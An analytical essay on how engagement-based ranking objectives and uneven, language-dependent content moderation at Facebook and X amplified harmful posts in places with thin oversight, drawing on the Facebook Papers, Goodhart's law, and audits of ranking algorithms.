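# How deployed objectives fail where oversight is thinnest, from violence on social media to AI agents

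## Background: objectives, proxies and uneven oversight

Large social media companies use software to decide which posts each user sees first, and people and other software to catch posts that break their rules. The ranking software can run in languages and countries where enforcement is weak. In October 2021 Facebook had more than 2.8 billion monthly users in over 190 countries, posting in more than 160 languages. Culliford and Heath (2021), in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally*, reported for Reuters that the company's rules for users were unavailable in about half of the roughly 110 languages its menus supported. In 2020 it had no software to detect misinformation in Burmese, or hate speech in the Ethiopian languages Amharic and Oromo. An employee who reviewed the company's defences that year found "significant gaps" in countries at risk of real-world violence,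 especially Myanmar and Ethiopia. Facebook replied that it had since built hate speech detection for both Ethiopian languages, and that native speakers reviewed posts in more than 70 languages.

Culliford and Heath worked from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, put the total at more than 1,300. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?* (2021), Haugen filed them with complaints that the company put profit ahead of safety and hid its research, so they are not a random sample, and her lawyers removed the names of users and lower-level staff before passing them to Congress. Some documents are undated, and Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), a report on Facebook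 and the persecution of Myanmar's Rohingya minority, relies on several of these. Many are posts and comment threads from an internal message board, and a former employee told Platformer, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that it is hard to know how much weight any one of them deserves without names and job titles. The documents are decent evidence of what some employees noticed, but weaker evidence of what executives decided.

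### The parts of the system

A *ranking system* is software that scores candidate posts and decides which ones a user sees first. Facebook's feed and YouTube's homepage both use one. A ranking system's *objective* is the quantity that engineers build or train it to increase. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) says that the systems on most social media pick the items most likely to draw clicks, likes, comments, reshares and other actions the platform can count. These actions are usually called *engagement*.

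Engagement is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want. A click on a headline, for example, stands in for satisfaction with the article. Ovadya and Thorburn grant that engagement is often an effective guide to what people want, but it can also reward people for making content that is misleading, outrageous or addictive. An objective is *misaligned* when pursuing it produces results that the people affected, or the system's own designers, would reject. For example, the objective of getting more comments would be misaligned if a feed achieved it by showing people posts that set them against their neighbours.

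Companies cannot simply drop the proxy. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point out that most AI technologies work by optimizing metrics, and that a list of things to avoid does not determine what to choose. For example, a company that bans false stories from its news feed must still decide which true ones to put at the top.

*Content moderation* means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing them or showing them less, for example by deleting a death threat after a user reports it. On a large platform, much of this starts with a *classifier*, a model that estimates the probability that a text or image belongs to some category, such as that a post in Hindi is hate speech. If the score is high, the platform can send the post to a human reviewer, remove it, or leave it up but rank it lower (*demotion*).

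*Oversight capacity* is a broader term that covers all the people, tools, data and authority available to notice a system's harmful behaviour and correct it. Examples include a Burmese-speaking reviewer and a button for reporting posts. For some years a defect in Facebook's review system hid the text that accompanied photos and videos in some of the posts users reported. In those cases Facebook had reviewers and a reporting button but lacked oversight capacity, because reviewers could not properly assess a death threat if it was in the hidden text. A network of civic technology groups and a former employee told Culliford and Heath that the company fixed the defect in 2020.

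A *slice* is one part of a deployment, such as a language, a region or a type of task, that someone measures separately. Posts in Bengali, for example, are a slice of Facebook. A company spokesperson defended Facebook's work in Hindi and Bengali by citing a fall in hate speech to 0.05% of what people see. That figure covered content in all countries, as the Daily News noted, so it did not show how much hate speech people saw in either language.

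### Goodhart's law

Proxies tend to become less reliable when people use them as targets. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. Roughly, if such gaps are not rare enough, the highest-scoring cases are increasingly the ones where the measure is most wrong. A feed whose engagement measure is slightly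 wrong for most posts and disastrously wrong for a few would be a candidate for the strong form, but whether any real feed has errors like this is an empirical question.

The law also covers several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four, three of which matter for ranked feeds. The other, causal Goodhart, arises when someone's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Below, *G* is the true goal, *M* is the proxy, and we assume that someone keeps only the cases where *M* is above some threshold.

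In *regressional* Goodhart, *M* = *G* + noise. Selecting for high *M* selects for both high *G* and high noise, so the selected items are predictably worse than their scores suggest. If goal and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, a post that scores two points above average on *M* is expected to be only one point above average on *G*. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, since high scorers are still better than the rest on average.

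*Extremal* Goodhart is worse, because the relationship between the proxy and the goal itself changes. In the version that Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, *G* equals *M* + *x* when *M* is at or below some level, and *M* + *y* above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings track storm damage well except in the strongest storms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the change is sharp. On a feed, a long comment thread under a wedding photo probably means that people are pleased, but the same number of comments under a rumour that a nearby ethnic group is planning an attack may mean that people are frightened or calling for revenge. Manheim and Garrabrant's "regions" are regions in a mathematical space of possible states, so applying the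 idea to countries and languages stretches it a little, but in both cases a proxy is checked in one region and then used in another.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals learns what the measure is and acts on that knowledge. For example, a propagandist who notices that angry replies widen a post's reach will write posts to provoke them. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the measure creates the incentive, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Page owners who start posting provocative material because reach earns money are more like the breeders than the propagandist. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to the training of language models.

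### Good on average, bad somewhere

A proxy can have all these faults and still look fine on average. Suppose a change to the ranking formula makes the feed one point better in 49 countries of equal size and ten points worse in a fiftieth. The average gain is 0.78 points, so the company ships the change. If the fiftieth country were smaller than the others and the company weighted its average by users, the damage would show up even less.

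The outcome depends on whether anyone corrects the bad results where they occur. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described the fault and the intended correction in a November 2018 note, reproduced in a file of emails from the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). Facebook's research suggested that wherever the company drew the line between allowed and forbidden content, people engaged more with posts as they got closer to it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Zuckerberg called this "a basic incentive problem". He wrote that moving the line would not help, because engagement would also rise near the new one. His remedy was to demote borderline posts, so that fewer people would see a post the closer it came to the line.

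But a company can only demote content it can recognise. Zuckerberg wrote that the whole plan depended on AI systems able to identify potentially harmful content, and those systems were uneven. Of the content Facebook took down, they had flagged 96% of the nudity before any user reported it, but only 52% of the hate speech. These figures don't measure how much harmful content the company missed. Zuckerberg expected that doing better on hate speech would take new technology and more language experts.

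So engagement shaped the feed everywhere, but the correction worked only where there was a working classifier. Lacking a classifier for a particular language may not matter much for photos, since detecting nudity does not require processing Amharic, but it matters a great deal for written threats. Users in a language without a working classifier got something close to the uncorrected objective.

### The claim and its premises

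The general claim is that a system with a misaligned objective does its worst damage where oversight is thinnest. It rests on three premises:

1. The objective rewards some harmful outputs.
2. Correcting those outputs depends on local oversight: people who know the language and the events, and tools that work in that language.
3. Companies distribute this oversight by cost and attention more than by risk.

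None of them mentions social media, so the argument might also apply to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps with limited human input.

Zuckerberg's note is close to an admission about rewards, and an internal document from August 2019 goes further. In a passage that Amnesty International quotes, it cited "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement were "a significant part" of why hate speech, divisive political speech and misinformation flourish. Putting a number on their effect requires comparing the ranked feed with a baseline, such as the same posts in chronological order.

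The premise about local correction fails to the extent that engineers can repair a feed without reading it, and sometimes they can. Facebook's data scientists found by 2019 that posts with many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity, and the company eventually cut that reaction's weight in the ranking to zero, as Platformer recounts. That change didn't require a Burmese-language classifier. The more such repairs exist, the less a shortage of local reviewers excuses the harm, and the more the blame shifts back to the objective.

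Facebook disputes that market size guided its moderation coverage more than risk did. The company told Culliford and Heath that it decides where to deploy AI based on the size of the market and an assessment of the country's risks, that it reviews its list of "at-risk" countries every six months, and that it pursues abuse abroad with the same intensity as at home. Risk therefore played some part, but languages in some of the at-risk countries still had no classifiers. Three former employees from the Asia Pacific and Middle East offices said that moderation in their regions had not been a priority for management. More than 90% of monthly users lived outside the United States and Canada, but the company invested most in moderation in the United States, according to Platformer's *The tier list*. This evidence suggests that market size mattered more than risk, but confirming it would take coverage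 figures for each country, and Facebook declined to say even how many countries lacked a working hate speech classifier.

If all three premises hold, harmful posts spread and stay up in certain places. Showing that those posts caused anyone to commit violence requires separate evidence.

### A flawed objective, hostile users and neglect

People who write about these cases often blur three different causes, partly because the same post can involve all of them.

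A flawed objective does harm even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Zuckerberg gave the example that, before Facebook changed its ranking, photos that came close to breaking its nudity rules got more engagement on average, because many people clicked on them.

Hostile users are people who set out to do harm and use the platform to do it. In 2018, the United Nations Human Rights Council said Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", as quoted in Gizmodo's *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public. Here's Why and How* (2021). Such people would still reach some readers if the feed sorted everything by time.

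Neglect is a failure to look after some users as well as others. A company presentation from January 2021 found "a huge gap" in the process for reporting hate speech in Afghanistan's local languages, and noted that the rules themselves were not available in Pashto or Dari, the country's main languages. Afghan users would have had these problems under any ranking formula.

The distinction matters because changing the formula does little about a missing translation, and hiring translators does not change the formula. It also matters for blame, and the parties emphasise different things. Zuckerberg opens his note with people who "misuse these tools" and gets to the incentive problem later. Amnesty International locates the root cause in a business model based on surveillance and profiling, though it also asks for more investment in local languages. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy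 management, rejected the charge about the objective outright in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2021): "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety." Yet some of the company's own staff had reasoned, in an internal passage quoted by Amnesty International, that if Facebook could have designed its algorithms differently, then it has taken some action, and that its responsibility grows the more actively it determines what users see.

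In practice, the causes interact. A hostile user writes a post, the ranking spreads it, and nobody who can read it is there to take it down. In principle, one could change one cause, hold the others fixed and see how much harm remains, for example by sorting the feed by time, banning the worst accounts or adding reviewers. But removing any one cause might have prevented most of the harm, so there may be no good answer to what percentage each contributed.

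## How an engagement objective decides what people see

Users of platforms like Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The software removes clearly illegal material, gathers candidate posts and then ranks them. The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that goal is too general to determine which of two posts to show a particular person, so the software ranks posts by predicted engagement.

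### From candidates to a sorted feed

X's feed is the easiest to follow in detail because X added the weights it uses to rank posts to its public code in August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by a commentator who read the code with the help of an AI model, traces what happens when a user opens the feed. The software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model makes about sixty predictions, most of them probabilities that the user will take some action, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to score the post. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of strangers' posts by 25%, it sorts the posts by score and keeps the top 50. Some of those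 then fail X's visibility rules, and 35 reach the user.

Without the adjustments, the formula is:

**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)**

The model learns the probabilities from what people do, but the company chooses the weights. In the August 2026 code, X gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and a report −234. The formula applies these weights to the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not to the number of likes or reports it has already received. Some users wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The weights also compensate for the rarity of some actions. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying, the like and the reply each add 0.05 to the score, even though a reply has ten times the weight.

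Facebook's feed works on the same principle. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, reported that each time a user refreshes the feed, the software gives every post a single score for that user, which can draw on more than 10,000 signals. Facebook used this scoring system in nearly every country and in more than 100 languages.

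### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product managers would stop aiming to help people find relevant content and would aim to help them interact more with friends and family. To measure this, the company used a weighted engagement score called *meaningful social interactions* (MSI). Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article, gave the points from internal documents:

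| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Facebook defended the change by saying that it put people's well-being ahead of the time they spent on the site. Zuckerberg cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends, and predicted that time spent would fall, which it did. When the Journal's article appeared, a spokesperson repeated to Fox Business, in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that engaging with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. According to an internal document described by KEYT, the company had also surveyed more than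 69,000 people about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. That is a good reason to give extra points for interactions with friends, but a weaker reason to make a comment worth thirty likes. The surveys also covered only five countries, all among Facebook's largest by monthly users, so they provided little evidence of what a comment meant in a smaller market.

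Facebook also had a business motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. By August 2018, tests showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

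### A calm post and an inflammatory one

Suppose the software is ranking two posts for the same user. The calm post is a photo of a village's new school. The inflammatory post is a rumour that people from a neighbouring ethnic group are about to attack the village. The weights below are the MSI points for three actions, without the multipliers, and the probabilities are invented for illustration.

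| Action | Weight | Calm post: probability | Calm post: points | Inflammatory post: probability | Inflammatory post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 7% | 0.35 |
| Comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 2% | 0.60 |
| **Score** | | | **0.60** | | **1.00** |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo as the rumour, but the formula ranks the rumour first. Most of the rumour's score comes from the 2% chance that the user will comment on it, and a comment is worth 30 points whether it is a threat, a frightened question or a correction. A user who tends to argue with false rumours would therefore see more of them.

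Suppose all the reactions to the rumour are angry, and engineers cut the weight of anger to zero. The rumour's score drops to 0.65, which is still higher than the photo's. To rank the photo above the rumour, they would also have to cut the weight of a comment to below 25.

### The weight of an angry reaction

Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook took three years to cut the weight of anger to zero. In 2017 the ranking software treated every emoji reaction as five likes, while the company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". In 2018 it cut all reactions to four likes. The five points in the MSI table probably date from before this cut. In 2019, after data scientists had linked anger to misinformation, staff proposed giving different emotions different weights, but the company dropped a worldwide version of the plan at the last minute. In 2020 it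 cut all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

Some people probably used the angry reaction to complain about a post. Zuckerberg had encouraged this by publicly telling a user that the reaction could signal dislike, but each use made Facebook show similar content more often.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the Post's headline singled out the least used reaction. People clicked "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so weighting the two equally did far more to promote posts that people loved. That is right about the totals, but the order of two posts depends on the reactions each one draws, and angry reactions were concentrated on bad posts. The five-point weight could therefore have promoted misinformation as well as many harmless posts.

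After the cut to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence but were as active as before, so in this case the harmful part of the objective had brought the company no extra activity.

High weights also weakened Facebook's other protections. A live video could get up to 600 times the usual weight, and nothing capped the total score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that some posts scored up to a billion. Facebook's usual demotion cut a score in half, so a post with a billion points would still have enough to reach the top of the feed.

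### What publishers and parties learned

An engagement objective affects which posts get written as well as their order, because people who post for a living watch which posts do well and write more like them.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained about this in an email to a senior Facebook official. Hagey and Horwitz report that he pointed to a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals struggled. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

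Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two company researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the change in ranking. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

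All of these people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that has turned nasty may prefer to blame an algorithm. The 80% figure is one team's own estimate. The change also does not seem to have favoured partisan outlets in general, since the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the same period, compared with 12% for ABC News. In 2019 Nieman Lab reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that divisive topics had risen on Facebook since the change, but warned that they might have risen anyway.

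Facebook's data scientists, who did not have the same reason to make excuses, reached a similar conclusion. One team cited Peretti's complaint in a memo and wrote that the company's approach had had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". Researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured. I trust these reports on the direction of the effect more than I trust any number in them.

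People also used cruder methods to push posts up the feed, such as leaving comments that contained only a full stop. Each of these counted for as much as 15 likes until Facebook changed the rule in 2020. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, said that people find some way to exploit any optimization and that the company had an integrity team to find and limit the damage.

### When a repair would lower MSI

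That team proposed several fixes. In April 2019 one data scientist suggested limiting *deep reshares*, which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on *downstream MSI*, a part of the ranking that boosted a post for the comments and shares it was likely to get as people passed it on. This would greatly favour a rumour that each reader forwards to several others. In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

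Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of content. Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In an April 2020 memo, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

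Facebook had already applied the repair to civic posts, so it is too strong to read the memo as a refusal to repair political content, as is sometimes done. The memo is also Stepanov's account of the meeting, not a transcript. But it does show that Facebook used MSI both as the feed's target and as the test that a repair had to pass. Since heated arguments produce comments, a repair that reduced those arguments was likely to fail the test. This fits badly with Bickert's statement that Facebook had not prioritized engagement over safety.

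In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### Audits of what ranking shows

Most of the evidence so far comes from Facebook's own staff. Outside researchers have mainly studied Twitter, because its users can switch between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which provides a baseline. *Amplification* is the extra exposure a post gets compared with that baseline. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) measures it as a ratio. For example, if 12% of posts in the ranked feed are angry and 6% in the chronological feed are, the ratio is 2. According to the paper, this ratio mixes the effect of ranking with the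 effect of a larger pool of posts, because the ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful audit for judging the objective itself, because the researchers also asked users what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed before that person could see them, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, said whether a political tweet attacked the other side, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

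The table shows the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
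| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows are relevant to the defence that engagement tracks what people value. Across all tweets, engagement did track it slightly. For political tweets, the ranked feed did worse than showing the newest posts. Someone who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that the ranking was a small improvement.

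Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So ranking by what people say they want has its own problems, although a pool of twenty tweets is too small to show how such a feed would work in practice.

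The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured a single moment. The ranked feed may also have changed the chronological feed used as the baseline. If users have already learned to write angrier posts, the chronological feed is angrier too, and comparing the two feeds misses that part of the effect. The comparison also misses the effect of accounts that people followed only because the ranked feed had shown them.

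In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the larger pool by looking only at posts from accounts people followed and checking which ones X promoted to its ranked "For You" feed. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 US users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The posts available from followed accounts matched users' stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values X amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' stated values (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A replication also found a gap between the parties, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, so the evidence of a negative correlation is stronger for Democrats.

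Epstein and colleagues' explanation is that people mostly like and repost what they agree with, but often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with posts would get more posts to argue with. The evidence about replies is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and if replies made up 6.8% of them, as they did of engagement in general, there were only about 65. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

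Other audits found more mixed effects on political content. An earlier study by Twitter staff and academics put about two million users on a chronological feed. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the study found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, mainly to study effects on political attitudes. The ranked feed increased engagement, and according to Nature Asia it showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets.

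It is therefore unsettled whether engagement ranking favours the extremes, but there is fairly good evidence that it favours anger. However, the three most detailed audits all used American participants, so we can't use their numbers to work out how much a feed in Burmese or Amharic amplified anger.

### How X has changed its weights

X no longer uses the weights that Epstein and colleagues studied. When their paper appeared in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that its finding was out of date. In posts quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier agreed that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that the company had known angry replies were making people see more of it. Bier wrote that in July X had given predicted replies a 15-fold boost on friends' posts, and that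 this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a smaller change in the code, which adds 15 points to the usual 5, making the weight four times as high, and applies only to original posts by people who follow each other.

X's repair resembles the multipliers for friends that Facebook had in 2018, which did not stop outrage from being rewarded there. X's may work better, since its effect depends on how the other weights are set, but so far the only figure for the improvement is Bier's. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told TechCrunch the company published its code so that people could audit and criticise it.

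The weights are hard to track because X keeps changing them. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the commentator Mick on a December 2026 release, puts the weight of a like at 0.708, up from 0.5 in August. Over the same months, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click grew in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72. X also began to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to those posts no longer count in the ranking. Mick could not confirm that this change was switched on, because one setting is missing from the public code.

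If this feature is on, it targets the feedback loop to authors more directly than a new weight would, because a post written to start a fight would lose the points it gets for starting one. But X's AI system Grok first has to recognise the bait, in whatever language the author wrote it.

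## How moderation was divided among countries and languages

Until 2021, Facebook's ability to recognise a harmful post in a given language depended on translated rules, a reporting form, classifiers, human reviewers and escalation teams. Some languages had all of these and others had almost none.

### From the rules to the reviewers

Users and reviewers need to be able to read the rules. In Pakistan, Facebook had no Urdu version of them and instead showed the English text running from right to left, as Urdu does, according to *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*, a Washington Post article carried in News India Times. Facebook told Culliford and Heath that it aimed to have the rules in 59 languages by the end of 2021 and in another 20 by the end of 2022.

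A user who sees a threat needs a form to report it. According to a January 2021 research note on Afghanistan, which Iyengar described in *Facebook has language blind spots around the world*, Facebook had translated only a few of its categories for reporting hate speech into Pashto, and its Pashto term for "hate speech" seemed to be wrong. Next Billion Network, the group that had complained about the hidden text in reported posts, warned Facebook in late 2019 that clumsy forms and missing translations were discouraging people from reporting. Losing those reports does the most damage where Facebook has no classifier, because there it learns of harmful posts mainly from its users.

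A classifier can flag a post before anyone reports it, but engineers have to train it on examples. Chakrabarti and Birch wrote in *Understanding Social Media and Conflict* (2019), a post on Facebook's own site, that for each new country the company had to "start from scratch" and find many good local examples. The usual method was to pay people to label a hundred thousand posts as hate or not hate, according to an internal memo quoted in Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*. Facebook lacked even a list of slurs for Afghanistan, so it couldn't build a basic word filter, MPR News reported in *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021).

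Engineers can save some of this work by training one model on many languages. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, a review written from Facebook's perspective, gives the example of XLM-R, which was trained on 100 languages and was on average only 1.5% less accurate than single-language models across a variety of tasks. Some patterns in hate speech carry over between languages, but a new insult for a local ethnic group probably doesn't. A model can also do well on average and still do badly in Oromo.

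Reports and flagged posts then go to human reviewers. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explained that software sends each report to a team by language or type of violation. If the company has too few people who read the language, it has to find help elsewhere. Berhan Taye, an analyst in Nairobi, works with volunteers to send Facebook lists of dangerous posts from Ethiopia. Taye told CNN that the company had occasionally asked activists to translate posts.

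A count of languages can also overstate what reviewers understand. Facebook's Arabic reviewers worked mainly in Casablanca and Essen, where contractors hired local people because of visa problems. An internal survey suggested that the Casablanca staff could handle all Arabic dialects. A study that Iyengar describes said this "cannot be the case", but expressed sympathy for the contractors' reasons for claiming it. Few or none of the reviewers spoke Yemeni, Libyan or Gulf dialects.

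Even reviewers who are fluent in a language depend on software to put the right posts at the front of the queue. King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, wrote that Facebook ordered posts by how widely they were spreading, how severe the harm was and how likely they were to break the rules. Without a classifier that works in the language, the software has little basis for judging severity or likelihood, which probably delays human review as well.

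Suspected misinformation goes to outside fact-checkers instead, who have the same problem. According to Mackintosh in *Facebook knew it was being used to incite violence in Ethiopia*, the news agency AFP had one fact-checker in Ethiopia, and until May 2021 Facebook's tool showed that person only posts in English.

Escalation teams take the cases that ordinary reviewers can't settle. They need people who follow the country's politics, and they see a post only if a reviewer recognises that it should be escalated.

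### How ranking and moderation combine

Moderation affects the order of the feed as well as what Facebook deletes. According to an internal post from 2020, which Kissane quotes, a model scores each post for relevance, and "additional ranking machinery" lowers the score if the software has identified the post as harmful. The internal post's author concluded that "there is no such thing as inaction on Feed", because the company assigns each post a single score either way.

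Facebook deals with posts it is unsure about by lowering their score. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) explained that the company sets a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would catch people who describe or condemn hate speech. It may show posts that fall below the threshold to fewer people. How much it reduces their reach depends on the classifier's confidence and on local conditions. According to *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (Sissons and Isaac, 2021), Facebook may reduce a post's reach less if the post has a 25% chance of being hate speech than if it has a 50% chance.

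Consider again the photo of the new school, which scored 0.60 for engagement, and the rumour of an attack, which scored 1.00. Suppose that

**final score = engagement score × (1 − demotion)**

and that only the rumour is at risk of demotion. The 50% cut below was Facebook's usual one in 2019. The 25% cut is invented.

| Classifier for the language | Demotion of rumour | Photo | Rumour | Shown first |
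|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | Photo |
| Exists but is unsure | 25% | 0.60 | 0.75 | Rumour |
| None | 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 | Rumour |

The photo comes first only if the demotion is more than 40%. Without a classifier, the software has no estimate of harm, so it demotes nothing and ranks posts by predicted engagement alone. The rumour also won't reach a reviewer until a user reports it.

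The situation in the middle row may have been common. Kissane quotes internal estimates that Facebook removed 3–5% of hate speech overall and 0.23% in Afghanistan. Rosen objected that removals are only part of the work, and these figures do leave out every post that Facebook demoted. But a classifier that finds so little to remove may not be confident enough to demote much either.

Missing classifiers also weakened one of the repairs to the ranking itself, the 2020 cut to downstream MSI for civic and health posts. The cut relied on classifiers to identify those posts, and the civic classifier had low coverage in many at-risk countries, according to the plan for Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a document published by Cameron and colleagues.

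Under that plan, Facebook staff wanted to test the repair on all posts, along with slowing down posts that were spreading quickly through reshares and demoting reshares of reshares. None of these measures requires software that can process Amharic. Staff wrote that, in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, such measures had caught more of the content that might lead to violence than any other tool. So Facebook could act against such content even where it lacked classifiers. But the plan reserved these measures for crises, and staff were also going to check how they affected MSI.

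### The tiers

At the end of 2019, the Facebook staff responsible for preventing harm met to hear where the company would provide extra protection around elections. Platformer describes four tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" for continuous monitoring, dashboards, alerts to election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, but with less enforcement and with alerts only around the election |
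| Two | 22 countries | No war rooms |
| Three | Everywhere else | Review of election material only if moderators escalated it |

Facebook also ranked countries by their risk of conflict, and Mackintosh reported that Ethiopia was in the highest tier of that ranking. The conflict tiers are easy to confuse with the election tiers. By December 2020, an effort to place language experts in countries had succeeded in six of ten "tier one" countries and in no tier-two country. These can't be the election tiers as they stood in 2019, because tier one then had only five countries.

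Facebook lacked some moderation tools even for countries high on its risk list. In 2020 it put Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia at the highest risk but had no misinformation classifiers for any of them. According to the Post, it also had no software to identify posts about covid-19 in those countries' languages. In India and Indonesia, both in the top two election tiers, it couldn't identify links to misinformation. The employee who had found "significant gaps" posted the audit to an internal group of about 1,500 people in June 2020.

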